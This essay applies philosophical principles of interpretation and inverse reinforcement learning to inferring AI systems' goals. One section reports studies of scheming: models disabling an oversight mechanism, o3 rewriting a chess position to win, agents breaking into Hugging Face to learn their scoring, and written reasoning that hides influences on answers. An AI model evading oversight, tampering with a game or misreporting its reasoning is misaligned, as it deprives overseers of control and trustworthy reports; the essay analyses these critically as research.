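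Three absurd pairs of planner and reward function fit any policy. Suppose a woman carries an umbrella on cloudy days and leaves it at home on sunny ones. On the first interpretation, she wants nothing, and she would behave the same way whatever she wanted. On the second, she does whatever brings the most immediate reward, and she gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does in each situation and 0 for anything else, so she doesn't care about staying dry. On the third, the planner and the rewards are both reversed, so everything she does has a reward of −1 and she always picks the action she likes least.

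The same thing happens in a much simpler case. An agent at a fork goes left 80% of the time. A common model of noisy choice is

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−bd)),

where d is how much more reward the agent gets from left than from right, and b is its degree of rationality. If b is large, the agent nearly always takes the better path. If b is 0, it chooses at random, and if b is negative, it tends to take the worse path. For P(left) to be 0.8, exp(−bd) must be 1/4, so bd must be 1.386. The observer learns nothing else about b or d.

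She could try to separate them by putting a mussel on the left path. Suppose the agent gets an extra reward of 1 from a mussel.

| Rationality (b) | Reward for left minus reward for right (d) | P(left) before | P(left) with a mussel on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 80% | 97% |
| 1 | 1.386 | 80% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 2.773 | 80% | 87% |
| −1 | −1.386 | 80% | 60% |

If the agent now goes left 92% of the time, the observer can conclude that b is 1 and that the agent prefers left only if she assumes that it likes mussels. An agent with b = −1 that dislikes mussels, so that the mussel is worth −1, has a new d of −2.386 and also goes left 92% of the time. The observer therefore can't tell whether the agent is rational and likes mussels or is perverse and dislikes them.

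She also can't tell whether b is 1 and the mussel is worth 1, or b is 2 and the mussel is worth 0.5. This matters much less, because those two agents have the same preferences measured in different units, whereas the perverse agent has the opposite preferences.

### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits can be turned into the policy in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward function, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few more lines of code can turn a program for the policy into any of the three absurd pairs, so these are about as simple as any pair that fits can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in the intended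 pair also adds little more than two minus signs to its program.

This holds for any programming language in which these few steps are short, but not for every language, since someone could design one in which the intended pair is a single character. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still doesn't favor the intended pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is considerably *more* complex than the absurd ones. To describe a human planner, we would have to specify the size of every bias in every situation and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The main conclusion doesn't need this conjecture, because the intended pair is at best as simple as the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity can't single it out.

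People nevertheless interpret each other all the time, and their interpretations often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about planners and rewards that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The principles of charity and humanity are attempts to say what these assumptions are, or ought to be.

We could also look inside the agent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one possible hand could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win and has judged from his manner that he will. We would know which if we could see whether she was calculating odds or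 thinking about Bob's confidence. But, as with Karl, we would first need a way to tell which events in her brain were about the cards and which were about Bob.

### Assuming that the agent chooses well

The usual remedy is to assume that the agent is rational apart from some noise, which here means assuming that b is positive. This excludes the perverse agent at the fork. Like charity, the assumption credits the agent with good sense before there is any evidence. In the economists' version of the model, the assumption is part of the definition of b, which is 1 divided by the size of the random influences on choice and so can't be negative.

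An observer who assumes only that an agent is rational can still conclude that it wants to do whatever it does. Rawat and Rust note that she can always set the reward for an action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. At the fork, this gives log 0.8 ≈ −0.223 for left and log 0.2 ≈ −1.609 for right. The difference of 1.386 is correct, but the observer has only restated what the agent does. To learn more, she also has to limit which goals the agent could have. Economists often assume that they know the reward for one action in every situation, such as 0 for leaving a shop without buying anything. If they are wrong about that reward, their model can fit all the behavior perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when circumstances change.

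Economists also commonly assume "rational expectations", meaning that the agent's beliefs about the results of its actions are true. This is even closer to Davidson's charity, in which the interpreter also attributes their own beliefs to the agent. Economists can sometimes drop this assumption when the goal is obvious. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game, and inferred from their serves how likely the players thought each kind of serve was to help them win.

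The assumption of noisy rationality is still common. *BiCQL-ML* (2025), for example, assumes it of the experts whose goals it infers. But it works badly when an agent keeps making the same mistake. A student might start a paper a month before the deadline, expect it to take two weeks, and miss the deadline. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, point out that noise can't properly explain this. We think the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, but the student could equally have overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

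### Modeling human mistakes

Another approach builds known human weaknesses into the planner, much as the principle of humanity lets us attribute mistakes we can understand. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models agents that have false beliefs and give in to temptation. It uses hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience.

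Suppose k is 1, and an agent values a meal at a vegetarian cafe at 10 and a donut at 6. The cafe is five steps away, and the route passes a donut shop after three. At the start, the cafe is worth 10/6 ≈ 1.7 to the agent and the donut is worth 6/4 = 1.5, so the agent sets off for the cafe. When it reaches the donut shop, the donut is worth 6 and the cafe, now two steps away, is worth 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so it goes in and eats a donut. An agent that foresaw this might take a longer route to avoid the shop.

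Evans and colleagues gave their model three journeys by an agent that ended up at a donut shop twice and once took a long way round to a cafe. A model that doesn't account for temptation would infer that the agent prefers donuts and treat the cafe journey as noise. Their model, which does account for temptation, gave a 59% probability that the agent prefers the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same journeys, 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe.

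That figure has a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so it is weak evidence that most people would agree with the model. But it does show that many people don't assume an agent prefers what it chooses most often. When people explained a single journey in their own words, they mentioned ignorance and simple preference more often than temptation. One said the agent "did not know there was a closer location".

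Evans and colleagues measured success against human judgments because they consider people experts at interpreting familiar behavior. This standard is reasonable for behavior like getting lunch, but it would be a poor test for a model of the gatherer, since people could agree about what the gatherer wants and all be wrong. Evans and colleagues name finding a better standard as a priority for future work.

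A mistake can make an agent easier to interpret, if we know what kind of mistake it is. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan describe an agent that could risk falling into a hole to reach one of two prizes. A rational agent walks away from the hole whichever prize it prefers, so we can't infer its preference from its behavior. An overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the prize it wants more. An interpreter who charitably assumed that this agent was rational would have to explain the risk some other way, perhaps by concluding that the agent didn't mind falling.

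### Learning the mistakes from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and for an unfamiliar agent there may be no list at all. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead. They simulated agents with various weaknesses in small mazes and trained a neural network to copy how each agent planned. They assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar mazes, but this doesn't exclude the perverse interpretation, so they needed a further assumption. In one version, they gave the network 7,000 examples in which they already knew the agent's goals. In another, they started the network as a copy of a perfect planner and let it adjust.

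They scored each method by the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred goals.

| Method | Average share of reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 80% |
| Learn the planner from known goals | 90% |
| Learn the planner, starting from perfect planning | 86% |
| Learn the planner from scratch, with no known goals | 3% |

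The last method learned almost nothing useful about what the agents wanted, yet it predicted their behavior well. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls of the mazes, it correctly predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from perfect planning. This illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's result in practice and shows why an interpretation shouldn't be judged only by its predictions.

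Learning how an agent plans is less accurate than already knowing. When agents planned perfectly, Shah and colleagues recovered 98% of the reward with an exact model of perfect planning, against about 87% with a learned planner. But the model of perfect planning recovered only 9% when the agents' choices were noisy. An interpreter who knows how an agent plans should therefore use that knowledge, but may do better to learn the planner if her assumptions about it could be wrong.

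*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on many examples of behavior paired with known goals, so that it learns to infer goals directly from behavior, without a planner. On the same mazes, the network recovered nearly all of the reward. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm reached towards an object's target location without ever picking the object up. The network inferred goals from these gestures well enough for a second program to move objects 82% of the way to their targets on average, compared with 90% for a program given the true goals.

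The method can also handle agents that are consistently wrong. Schwarzer and colleagues tested arms that reached for the wrong place in a regular way. In the most extreme case, the arms reached for the mirror image of the target. The network can learn to reverse the mistake if the examples show where the target really was. An interpreter who assumed near-rational choice would look for the target in the wrong place every time.

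But the examples must come from agents that behave the same way as the one we want to interpret, and somebody must already know what those agents wanted. Researchers can set people's goals by assigning them a task. They could perhaps assume that the gatherer wants food after a day without any, but they would still have to assume that it plans the same way when it collects stones.

### How wrong can the assumed planner be?

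Skalse and Abate prove that a nearly correct model of how an agent plans often doesn't lead to nearly correct conclusions about its goals. If an observer assumes perfect planning, any error in that assumption can lead to the wrong goals. Assuming noisy rationality allows for several kinds of error, but none of the standard models tolerates even a tiny error about how much the agent discounts the future.

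To see why, suppose an observer thinks the agent that knocks on doors values tomorrow's reward at 91% of today's, when the true figure is 90%. She can add a reward of 91 for knocking and a cost of 100 for leaving to its reward function without changing her predictions, because she thinks the agent discounts that cost to 91. But an agent with this reward function and the true discount factor would discount the cost to 90, and so gain 1 from each visit. If she had added 91,000 and 100,000 instead, it would gain 1,000, which could outweigh everything else it wanted. Skalse and Abate show that, on a scale where opposite goals are 1 apart, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible, however small the error in the discount factor.

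This is a result about the worst case. A sensible observer wouldn't attribute to an agent enormous rewards that always cancel, but in ruling them out she again relies on an assumption about what agents are likely to want.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the planner with a weaker assumption, a limit on how much reward each agent loses through its mistakes. Suppose the rewards for left and right add up to 1 and the agent at the fork loses at most 0.1 on average. If left is better by x, the agent loses x the 20% of the time it goes right, so x can be as large as 0.5. If right is better by x, the agent loses x the 80% of the time it goes left, so x can't exceed 0.125. The perverse interpretation is still possible, but only if the agent's preference for right is slight.

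A second agent with the same goals can narrow the range. If it always goes left and loses at most 0.05, right can't be better by more than 0.05. Kim and colleagues prove that adding agents never widens the set of possible rewards, and that the set can come close to the correct one even if none of the agents is close to perfect. But equal rewards for both paths always remain possible, since an agent that doesn't care where it goes can't make a mistake. The observer also needs some way to learn the limit on each agent's losses. For human experts she might ask other experts, but she can't do this for an agent whose goals nobody knows.

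### Where the comparison with charity and humanity fails

The assumption of near-rational choice covers only part of charity and is close to the constraint Lewis called rationalization. Unlike Davidson's principle, it doesn't require the agent's beliefs to be mostly true or its desires to be good, so it assumes fewer human-like goals.

Models of human bias also capture only part of the principle of humanity. Grandy wanted interpreters to assume that an agent's desires depend on its surroundings roughly as ours do. Evans and colleagues don't assume this. Before observing any behavior, they treat every strength of desire within a fixed range as equally likely. The goals in their model are human-like because the agent can only want to eat at one restaurant or another. A planner with human biases would also be the wrong model for an agent with unfamiliar weaknesses, such as the one that can't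 access on even dates what it learned on odd dates. Henderson's principle of explicability, which bases interpretation on what psychology can explain about the agent itself, is a better match for methods that learn a planner from data.

Philosophers can also question whether all of Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs are real alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an agent has a true reward function, which its behavior may not reveal. But if wanting something involves being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about, as Stalnaker held, then no agent could always do what it least wants. Setting b to −1 and d to −1.386 would be a confusing way to describe an agent that prefers to go left. This is a good reply to the case of complete reversal, but it doesn't help with the agent that eats donuts on the way to the cafe. That agent is disposed to pursue both, and we still have to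 decide which it prefers.

A radical interpreter has to work out how an agent divides up the world, while inverse reinforcement learning starts from a list of states and actions that researchers wrote. The algorithm can attribute only goals that can be defined in terms of that list. If the list includes the positions of the floorboards but not of the magnets, an agent that avoids magnets will seem to dislike a particular floorboard.

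## How do the principles apply to AI systems?

Someone who interprets an AI system can know far more about it than the biologists know about the gatherer. She may have a record of everything that went into its training, and she can copy the system, put the copies in the same situation a thousand times and read the numbers inside them. But Davidson, Grandy and Lewis had in mind agents with a present situation and a past, and it isn't always clear what these are for an AI system.

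### The coin at the end of the level

The program that ran past the coin is a good first example because its training history is simple and fully recorded. Langosco and colleagues trained it by giving it 10 points for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, and they moved it afterward.

Suppose a program runs to the right, past a coin. An interpreter who follows the principle of charity will assume that the program's beliefs are true, and therefore that it knows where the coin is. Since the program runs past the coin anyway, the interpreter will conclude that it can't want the coin very much and must want something it gets by running right. Knowledge maximization supports the same conclusion.

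The intelligibility reading of the principle of humanity suggests that the program may instead want the coin and expect it in the usual place. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, the program trained on 100,000 levels. If we treat these as 100,000 sightings of a coin at the right-hand end, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 100,001/100,002 that the next coin will be there too. The program's error would then be explicable, like that of a commuter who walks to her usual platform despite a sign announcing a change, and its goal would be the one its trainers rewarded.

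I think the first interpretation is better. A commuter who came across her train at another platform would get on it, whereas the program in *CoinRun* did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right, past it. The program collected the coin in 59.1% of levels, but this is weak evidence that it wanted coins, because a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%. The small difference may only mean that the program had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

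Langosco and colleagues also found, across 950 images, that whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to their program's average estimate of future reward. This makes it hard to see how the program could have a belief about *coins*, even a belief that the coin is at the end, one so firm that seeing the coin elsewhere doesn't change it. If nothing in the program responds to coins, we have no more reason to credit it with false beliefs about them than to credit someone who says "whales" nest in trees with false beliefs about whales. The evidence isn't entirely consistent, because a map of which parts of the picture affected the estimate did highlight the coin, though it highlighted the end wall at least as much.

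To work out fairly what we would want given the program's history, we have to imagine someone who has never seen anything except its training levels. For her, the reward always came with a coin, a wall, the right-hand edge and a long run to the right. She could come to want any of these, and nothing in her history favors one over the others. We would want the coin if we were at the controls ourselves, because we have seen coins and video games before.

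A different training history can make the answer clearer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which also repeated the experiment, found that a program trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level later went for coins anywhere. The researchers learned that a fifth was enough by training the program and watching it, and nobody could have worked this out by imagining the program's past.

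### What counts as a language model's past?

The developers of a chatbot such as ChatGPT first train a network to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. They then reward it for answers that score well, often because people prefer them. Finally, someone gives it a prompt, which may include instructions that the user never sees.

Each of these stages could count either as evidence or as training, the two parts of a life history that Lewis distinguished.

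| Part of the history | If it counts as evidence | If it counts as training |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The model has read that Paris is the capital of France | It has picked up the habits of the people who wrote the text |
| Rewards | It has found out which answers people like | It has come to want to give helpful answers |
| Prompt | It has learned that the user is a nurse | It has taken on the character that the prompt describes |

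Suppose a user asks a model whether it would like a holiday, and it replies that it would love a week by the sea. An interpreter following charity will take the reply as true unless something counts against it. The similarity reading of humanity makes the reply even more convincing, since anyone who had answered millions of questions without a break would want a rest. But the model has no body to get tired, and its reply can be explained by its training text, whose writers often said such things about holidays. If the developers had rewarded the model for denying that it gets tired, it would have denied it, and the denial would be equally poor evidence about what it wants.

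No human could have a large language model's history. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 3.5 billion words in eighty years, and developers train large models on trillions. The more serious difficulty is that a human reader would get hungry and bored, and would fear death. If we include these feelings when we imagine having the model's history, we will ascribe to the model goals that come from our own bodies, but if we leave them out, it is hard to say what the reader would want.

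The question has a much more definite answer for beliefs. Someone who had read all the text a model was trained on would believe that Paris is the capital of France, and might also believe a popular myth if more pages repeated it than corrected it. The principle of humanity therefore explains many of a model's mistakes fairly well. Chalmers suggests that a model's consistently giving the same wrong answer points to a false belief. If its answer changes with the wording of the question, the model may have no stable belief, as sometimes happens with people.

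Prompts raise a further problem because they can change whose history we should consider. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare a language model to an actor who can play an autocrat or a gangster on request. We can't infer what the actor wants from the autocrat's willingness to lock up dissidents. Similarly, if a prompt describes a retired sea captain, the model may write that it longs to be back on the water. The captain's life makes sense of the longing, while the model's history explains why it would write this about a captain. If that history supports attributing any desire to the model, it is a desire to play the part well. An interpreter therefore has to decide whether she is interpreting the captain or the model before she can apply the principle of humanity.

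An interpreter can make some progress in separating a model's own goals from those of a character it is playing by changing the prompt and seeing which goals stay the same. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) distinguishes a model's passing goals, such as winning a game against a user, from more entrenched ones, such as answering questions helpfully. A goal that stayed the same whatever character the model played would be a much better candidate for something the model itself wants.

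Cappelen and Dever also reply to the objection that a model doesn't have goals because its developers merely trained it to act in certain ways. Parents instill many interests in their children, and those interests are still the children's own. If evolution can give animals aims, they argue, it would be "unacceptably anthropocentric" to deny that training can give them to a neural network. This is a good reply to the claim that a trained goal can't be a real one, but it doesn't establish *which* goals the training produced. As the coin example shows, they may differ from the ones the trainers rewarded.

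### When the agent already speaks our language

Davidson's interpreter in the village had to work out what "Mika sevo" meant before she could learn much about what Ila thought. A language model writes fluent English, so its interpreter seems to skip this stage.

Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In "Turing's Test" (1990), Davidson simplified this to a conversation with a single object, after which the interrogator decides whether it thinks. If the object replied in good English and showed an apparent knowledge of the world, Davidson accepted that thought must be responsible somewhere, but it might be the thought of a programmer who had connected the words with one another but not with anything else. The object could mean something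 quite different by its words, or nothing, and the interrogator couldn't tell from the replies alone.

Davidson concluded that the interrogator has to bring the object into the open, watch it respond to things they can both observe, and learn about its past. He imagined someone who had learned the word "dog" from "cogs", animals that look exactly like dogs but aren't. When this person meets a real dog and says "That's a dog", he is mistaken, because his word means cog. A computer that has never had anything to do with dogs doesn't mean dog by the word either. In Davidson's view, an artefact thinks only if a human interpreter can understand it, which requires it to resemble a person physically in important ways and to have the right sort of history.

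In a companion essay, "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson argued that a chess computer doesn't really want to win, because wanting one thing requires wanting many others that compete with it. Ordinary desires also "grow stale with repeated frustration". Similarly, a computer that gives the time of a flight from Turin doesn't know when the flight leaves, because it doesn't know what a flight is.

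The Turin example is no longer very persuasive. A current language model can explain what a flight is, find Turin on a map and rebook a passenger who has missed the plane. An interpreter can also watch such models edit files, run programs and describe photographs, so she can often compare their words with things she can see too.

The requirement about history is harder to assess. Cappelen and Dever appeal to externalism, the view that what our words refer to depends partly on our connections with the world outside our heads. We can talk about Plato, and about mountains we have never visited, because other people's words connect us with them. A model trained on the writings of people who have met dogs may be connected with dogs in the same way. Davidson doubted that a programmer's knowledge of dogs could give a computer's words their meaning. But training, unlike typing in a rule, adjusts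 a model's use of "dog" to a vast number of sentences by people who were talking about dogs. A child who lives in a city learns the word "walrus" in much the same way.

I find this convincing about what a model's words mean, but it doesn't help much with what the model desires. The model that wrote about a week by the sea may well mean sea by "sea", but that doesn't tell us whether it wants to go there.

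In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever tried to remove human-centered assumptions from externalist theories of meaning so that the theories could apply to AI systems. On that approach, if a credit-scoring system produces the words "Lucie is high risk", we need a theory to show that the output means that Lucie is high risk. In the later *Going Whole Hog*, they start instead from the observation that ChatGPT can tell us that Paris is the capital of France, and hold that a theory of meaning has to fit this fact. An agent that answers a question normally understands it, has beliefs about the subject and has some aim in answering. From such connections, they conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent.

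This is charity on a large scale, and it makes the model's mind look much like ours. We can usually infer from a person's answer that she wanted to tell us something, because answering and wanting go together in people. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, asks whether language models converse for such reasons. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reason in the opposite direction from Cappelen and Dever. They hold that a model's outputs can have literal meanings only if the model has certain intentions, which it can't plausibly have. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) rejects the conclusion that the outputs are meaningless. It agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional theories contain human-centered assumptions, but criticizes the two for leaving important questions unexplored.

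An interpretationist would ask whether attributing beliefs and desires to a model explains its behavior better than the alternatives do. One alternative is that a model passes on human meanings, as a library does. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* defends this view for much of what models write, but finds it hard to reconcile with cases in which a model uses a new name for a new thing, because no earlier author could have given the name its reference. Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether a model's dispositions to act are stable enough for it to have desires, and find the evidence inconclusive.

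Cappelen and Dever asked Claude, Anthropic's model, what it wanted besides answering questions. It listed several wants, including understanding users, being helpful within ethical bounds and correcting its mistakes. Charity favors accepting the list because any conscientious assistant would want these things, but developers also train models to describe themselves in such terms. Claude might be equally likely, say 95%, to produce the list whether it had the desires or had only learned to write about itself that way. Under Bayes' rule, the list would then not change the probability of either hypothesis. An interpreter would learn more by checking whether Claude corrects a mistake that nobody else has noticed, when leaving it alone would earn a higher score.

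### Seeing too much and seeing too little

Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a young chimpanzee named Washoe 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and people took this as evidence that she could combine words to describe something new. But she may equally have been naming the water and then the bird.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, use the history of ape language research to warn people who study scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers don't want. Ape language research lost most of its support after Herbert Terrace filmed a chimpanzee named Nim and counted his signs. Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. In his 16-sign "sentence", Nim repeatedly asked for an orange. A simpler explanation than language was that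 he had learned to keep signing until the treat arrived.

In one study of scheming, researchers told AI models to make public transport more efficient and added that nothing else mattered. The models then found information suggesting that their developers had a different goal, and were given an opportunity to disable an oversight mechanism. They sometimes disabled it. We can easily imagine wanting to protect a project from people who would abandon it, so the principle of humanity suggests that the models wanted this too. But they may simply have been following the instruction.

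Summerfield and colleagues propose changing a test scenario's story while keeping its structure. For example, researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better. If the model alternates between the two, nobody will suspect it of scheming. When a model alternates between finishing its task and obeying an instruction to shut down, the conflict between instructions may be much the same, but readers who fear death themselves are likely to interpret the behavior as fear of death.

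They raise a similar objection to a study of whether models know when researchers are evaluating them. The models read transcripts of conversations and did better than chance at picking out those that came from evaluations. But a program that can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones doesn't necessarily know whether its own computer is indoors. To show that a model knows its *present* conversation is an evaluation, researchers would need to find that this fact changes how the model behaves.

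Summerfield and colleagues don't deny that AI systems could scheme, and they accept some of the evidence, such as a chess study's finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of its games. But they object to the same study counting unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, since an unexpected move may just be a bad one.

Their simpler explanations are also interpretations. A model has to respond to what an instruction means in order to follow it, and "it wants to do as it is told" attributes a human motive to the model just as "it wants to protect its project" does. We also can't choose between the two explanations by their simplicity, if we measure it as Armstrong and Mindermann did. The instruction hypothesis is better supported because it also predicts what models do when the story is about desserts.

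Some of the evidence now comes from real events. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that after AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the evaluation group METR judged that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how they were scored. Developers reward models for high scores, so an interpreter can find this motive plausible without asking what she would have wanted in the agents' place.

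Interpreters can also err by demanding that an AI system resemble humans too closely. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two ways of underrating a model. In *auxiliary oversight*, a researcher overlooks something that stops the model from showing an ability it has. For example, a model may get a long sum wrong when it has to answer with a single number, but get it right when it can write out the steps. In *mechanistic chauvinism*, a researcher refuses to count a model's success as genuine because the model used a different method from the one humans use.

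Auxiliary oversight is a failure of charity, since the researcher blames the agent before considering whether the test was at fault. Mechanistic chauvinism comes from misusing Grandy's principle of humanity as a criterion for having a mind. The principle is a guide to choosing between interpretations, so an agent whose attitudes are related to one another differently from ours may still have attitudes.

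The two warnings are compatible because Summerfield and colleagues are mostly worried about goals, and Millière and Rathkopf about competence. An interpreter can accept that a model plans well, by methods unlike ours, while doubting that it has the goals a human planner would have. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) recommends that people who study AI cognition learn from researchers on animal cognition, who now study bees and octopuses as well as apes.

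### Does it help to look inside?

Evidence from inside an AI system can make an interpreter much less dependent on the principle of humanity, because she can find out how the system works instead of assuming that it works as she does. Such evidence does less to reduce her dependence on the principle of charity.

Chalmers hopes that researchers will eventually build a "thought log", a program that lists another system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Anyone with such a log would hardly need a principle of interpretation, but researchers would first have to build it, and current methods rely on assumptions very like those of Davidson and Lewis.

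One method is to train a *probe*, a small program for reading a particular fact from a network's activity. Chalmers describes a network that learned to play the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes to tell from its activity whether, for instance, there was a black piece on the square e4. They labelled each example with what was really on the square, so they were looking for a state that matched the truth. This makes sense only if the network usually represents the board correctly, which is the assumption Davidson's principle of correspondence would have them make.

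A match alone could be a coincidence, so the researchers also altered the network's activity, replacing the pattern for a black piece with the pattern for a white one. The network's moves were then more appropriate to a white piece. This is strong evidence that the network represents the board, but only if we assume that its moves suit the position it represents. That assumption is close to Lewis's constraint of rationalization.

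Goals are harder to probe for because a probe needs labels. Anyone can check what is on the square e4, but nobody has a list of what the network really wants. Chalmers notes that it isn't obvious how to extend probes to goals without independent information about them. Researchers might create labels by rewarding a network for pursuing a goal they choose, but the labels could be wrong. They might label a network "wants coins" when it only wants to go right.

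Another method, the *sparse auto-encoder*, doesn't need labels in advance. It is a second network that describes the first network's activity using a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest auto-encoder had 34 million features. One feature responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When researchers amplified that feature, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

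Someone still has to interpret the features. Just under half seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did the interpreting. The labels can also suggest more than the evidence supports. Chalmers discusses a feature that was active when the model flattered people, which researchers associated with sycophancy. The model might have had the goal of flattering someone, but it might also have been sycophantic without that goal, or even without the concept of sycophancy, as a person can be.

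Labeling parts of an AI system in ordinary English may also hide what is unfamiliar about them. Cappelen and Dever discuss a study in which GPT-4 tried to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model. It associated one neuron with truth, skin or sun. Perhaps that neuron has several functions, or perhaps it responds to something for which we have no word. Only a small fraction of the neurons received descriptions that captured much of their behavior. Cappelen and Dever add that an AI system might represent the world in a form with nothing like our subjects and predicates, as a very strange map might. In that case, Davidson's method could not produce a translation, even if we could see that the system was intelligent.

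They go further and argue that finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a mental state. They imagine a speaker who puts sentences together with rough shortcuts learned from other people's corrections. They think she follows the rules of grammar, even though a scan of her brain as she spoke would find only the shortcuts. This is a reasonable point about what it is to follow a rule, but it is less of a problem for an interpreter who treats internal states as evidence, because evidence can be useful without being conclusive.

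The most convenient evidence is the reasoning that many models write out in English before they answer, but this reasoning can omit things that influenced the answer. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which researchers added hints about the right answer to multiple-choice questions. The hints frequently changed the models' answers but were acknowledged in the written reasoning in only 20 to 30% of cases. An interpreter therefore has to treat this reasoning as she would any other speech. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) include the idea that models must reason in natural language among the anthropomorphic assumptions that may be holding research back.

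Internal evidence is especially useful when it reveals a mistake that no person would make. In an experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers found the part of a language model that seemed to store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and changed it to Rome. The model then completed sentences as if the tower were in Rome, and advised people who wanted to see it to fly there. On either principle, we would say that the model now believed the tower was in Rome. But when researchers gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed that the tower had moved could complete both kinds of sentence. An interpreter who knows this can say that the model connects the Eiffel Tower with Rome in one direction only, and she won't expect it to mention the tower when a tourist asks what to see in Rome.
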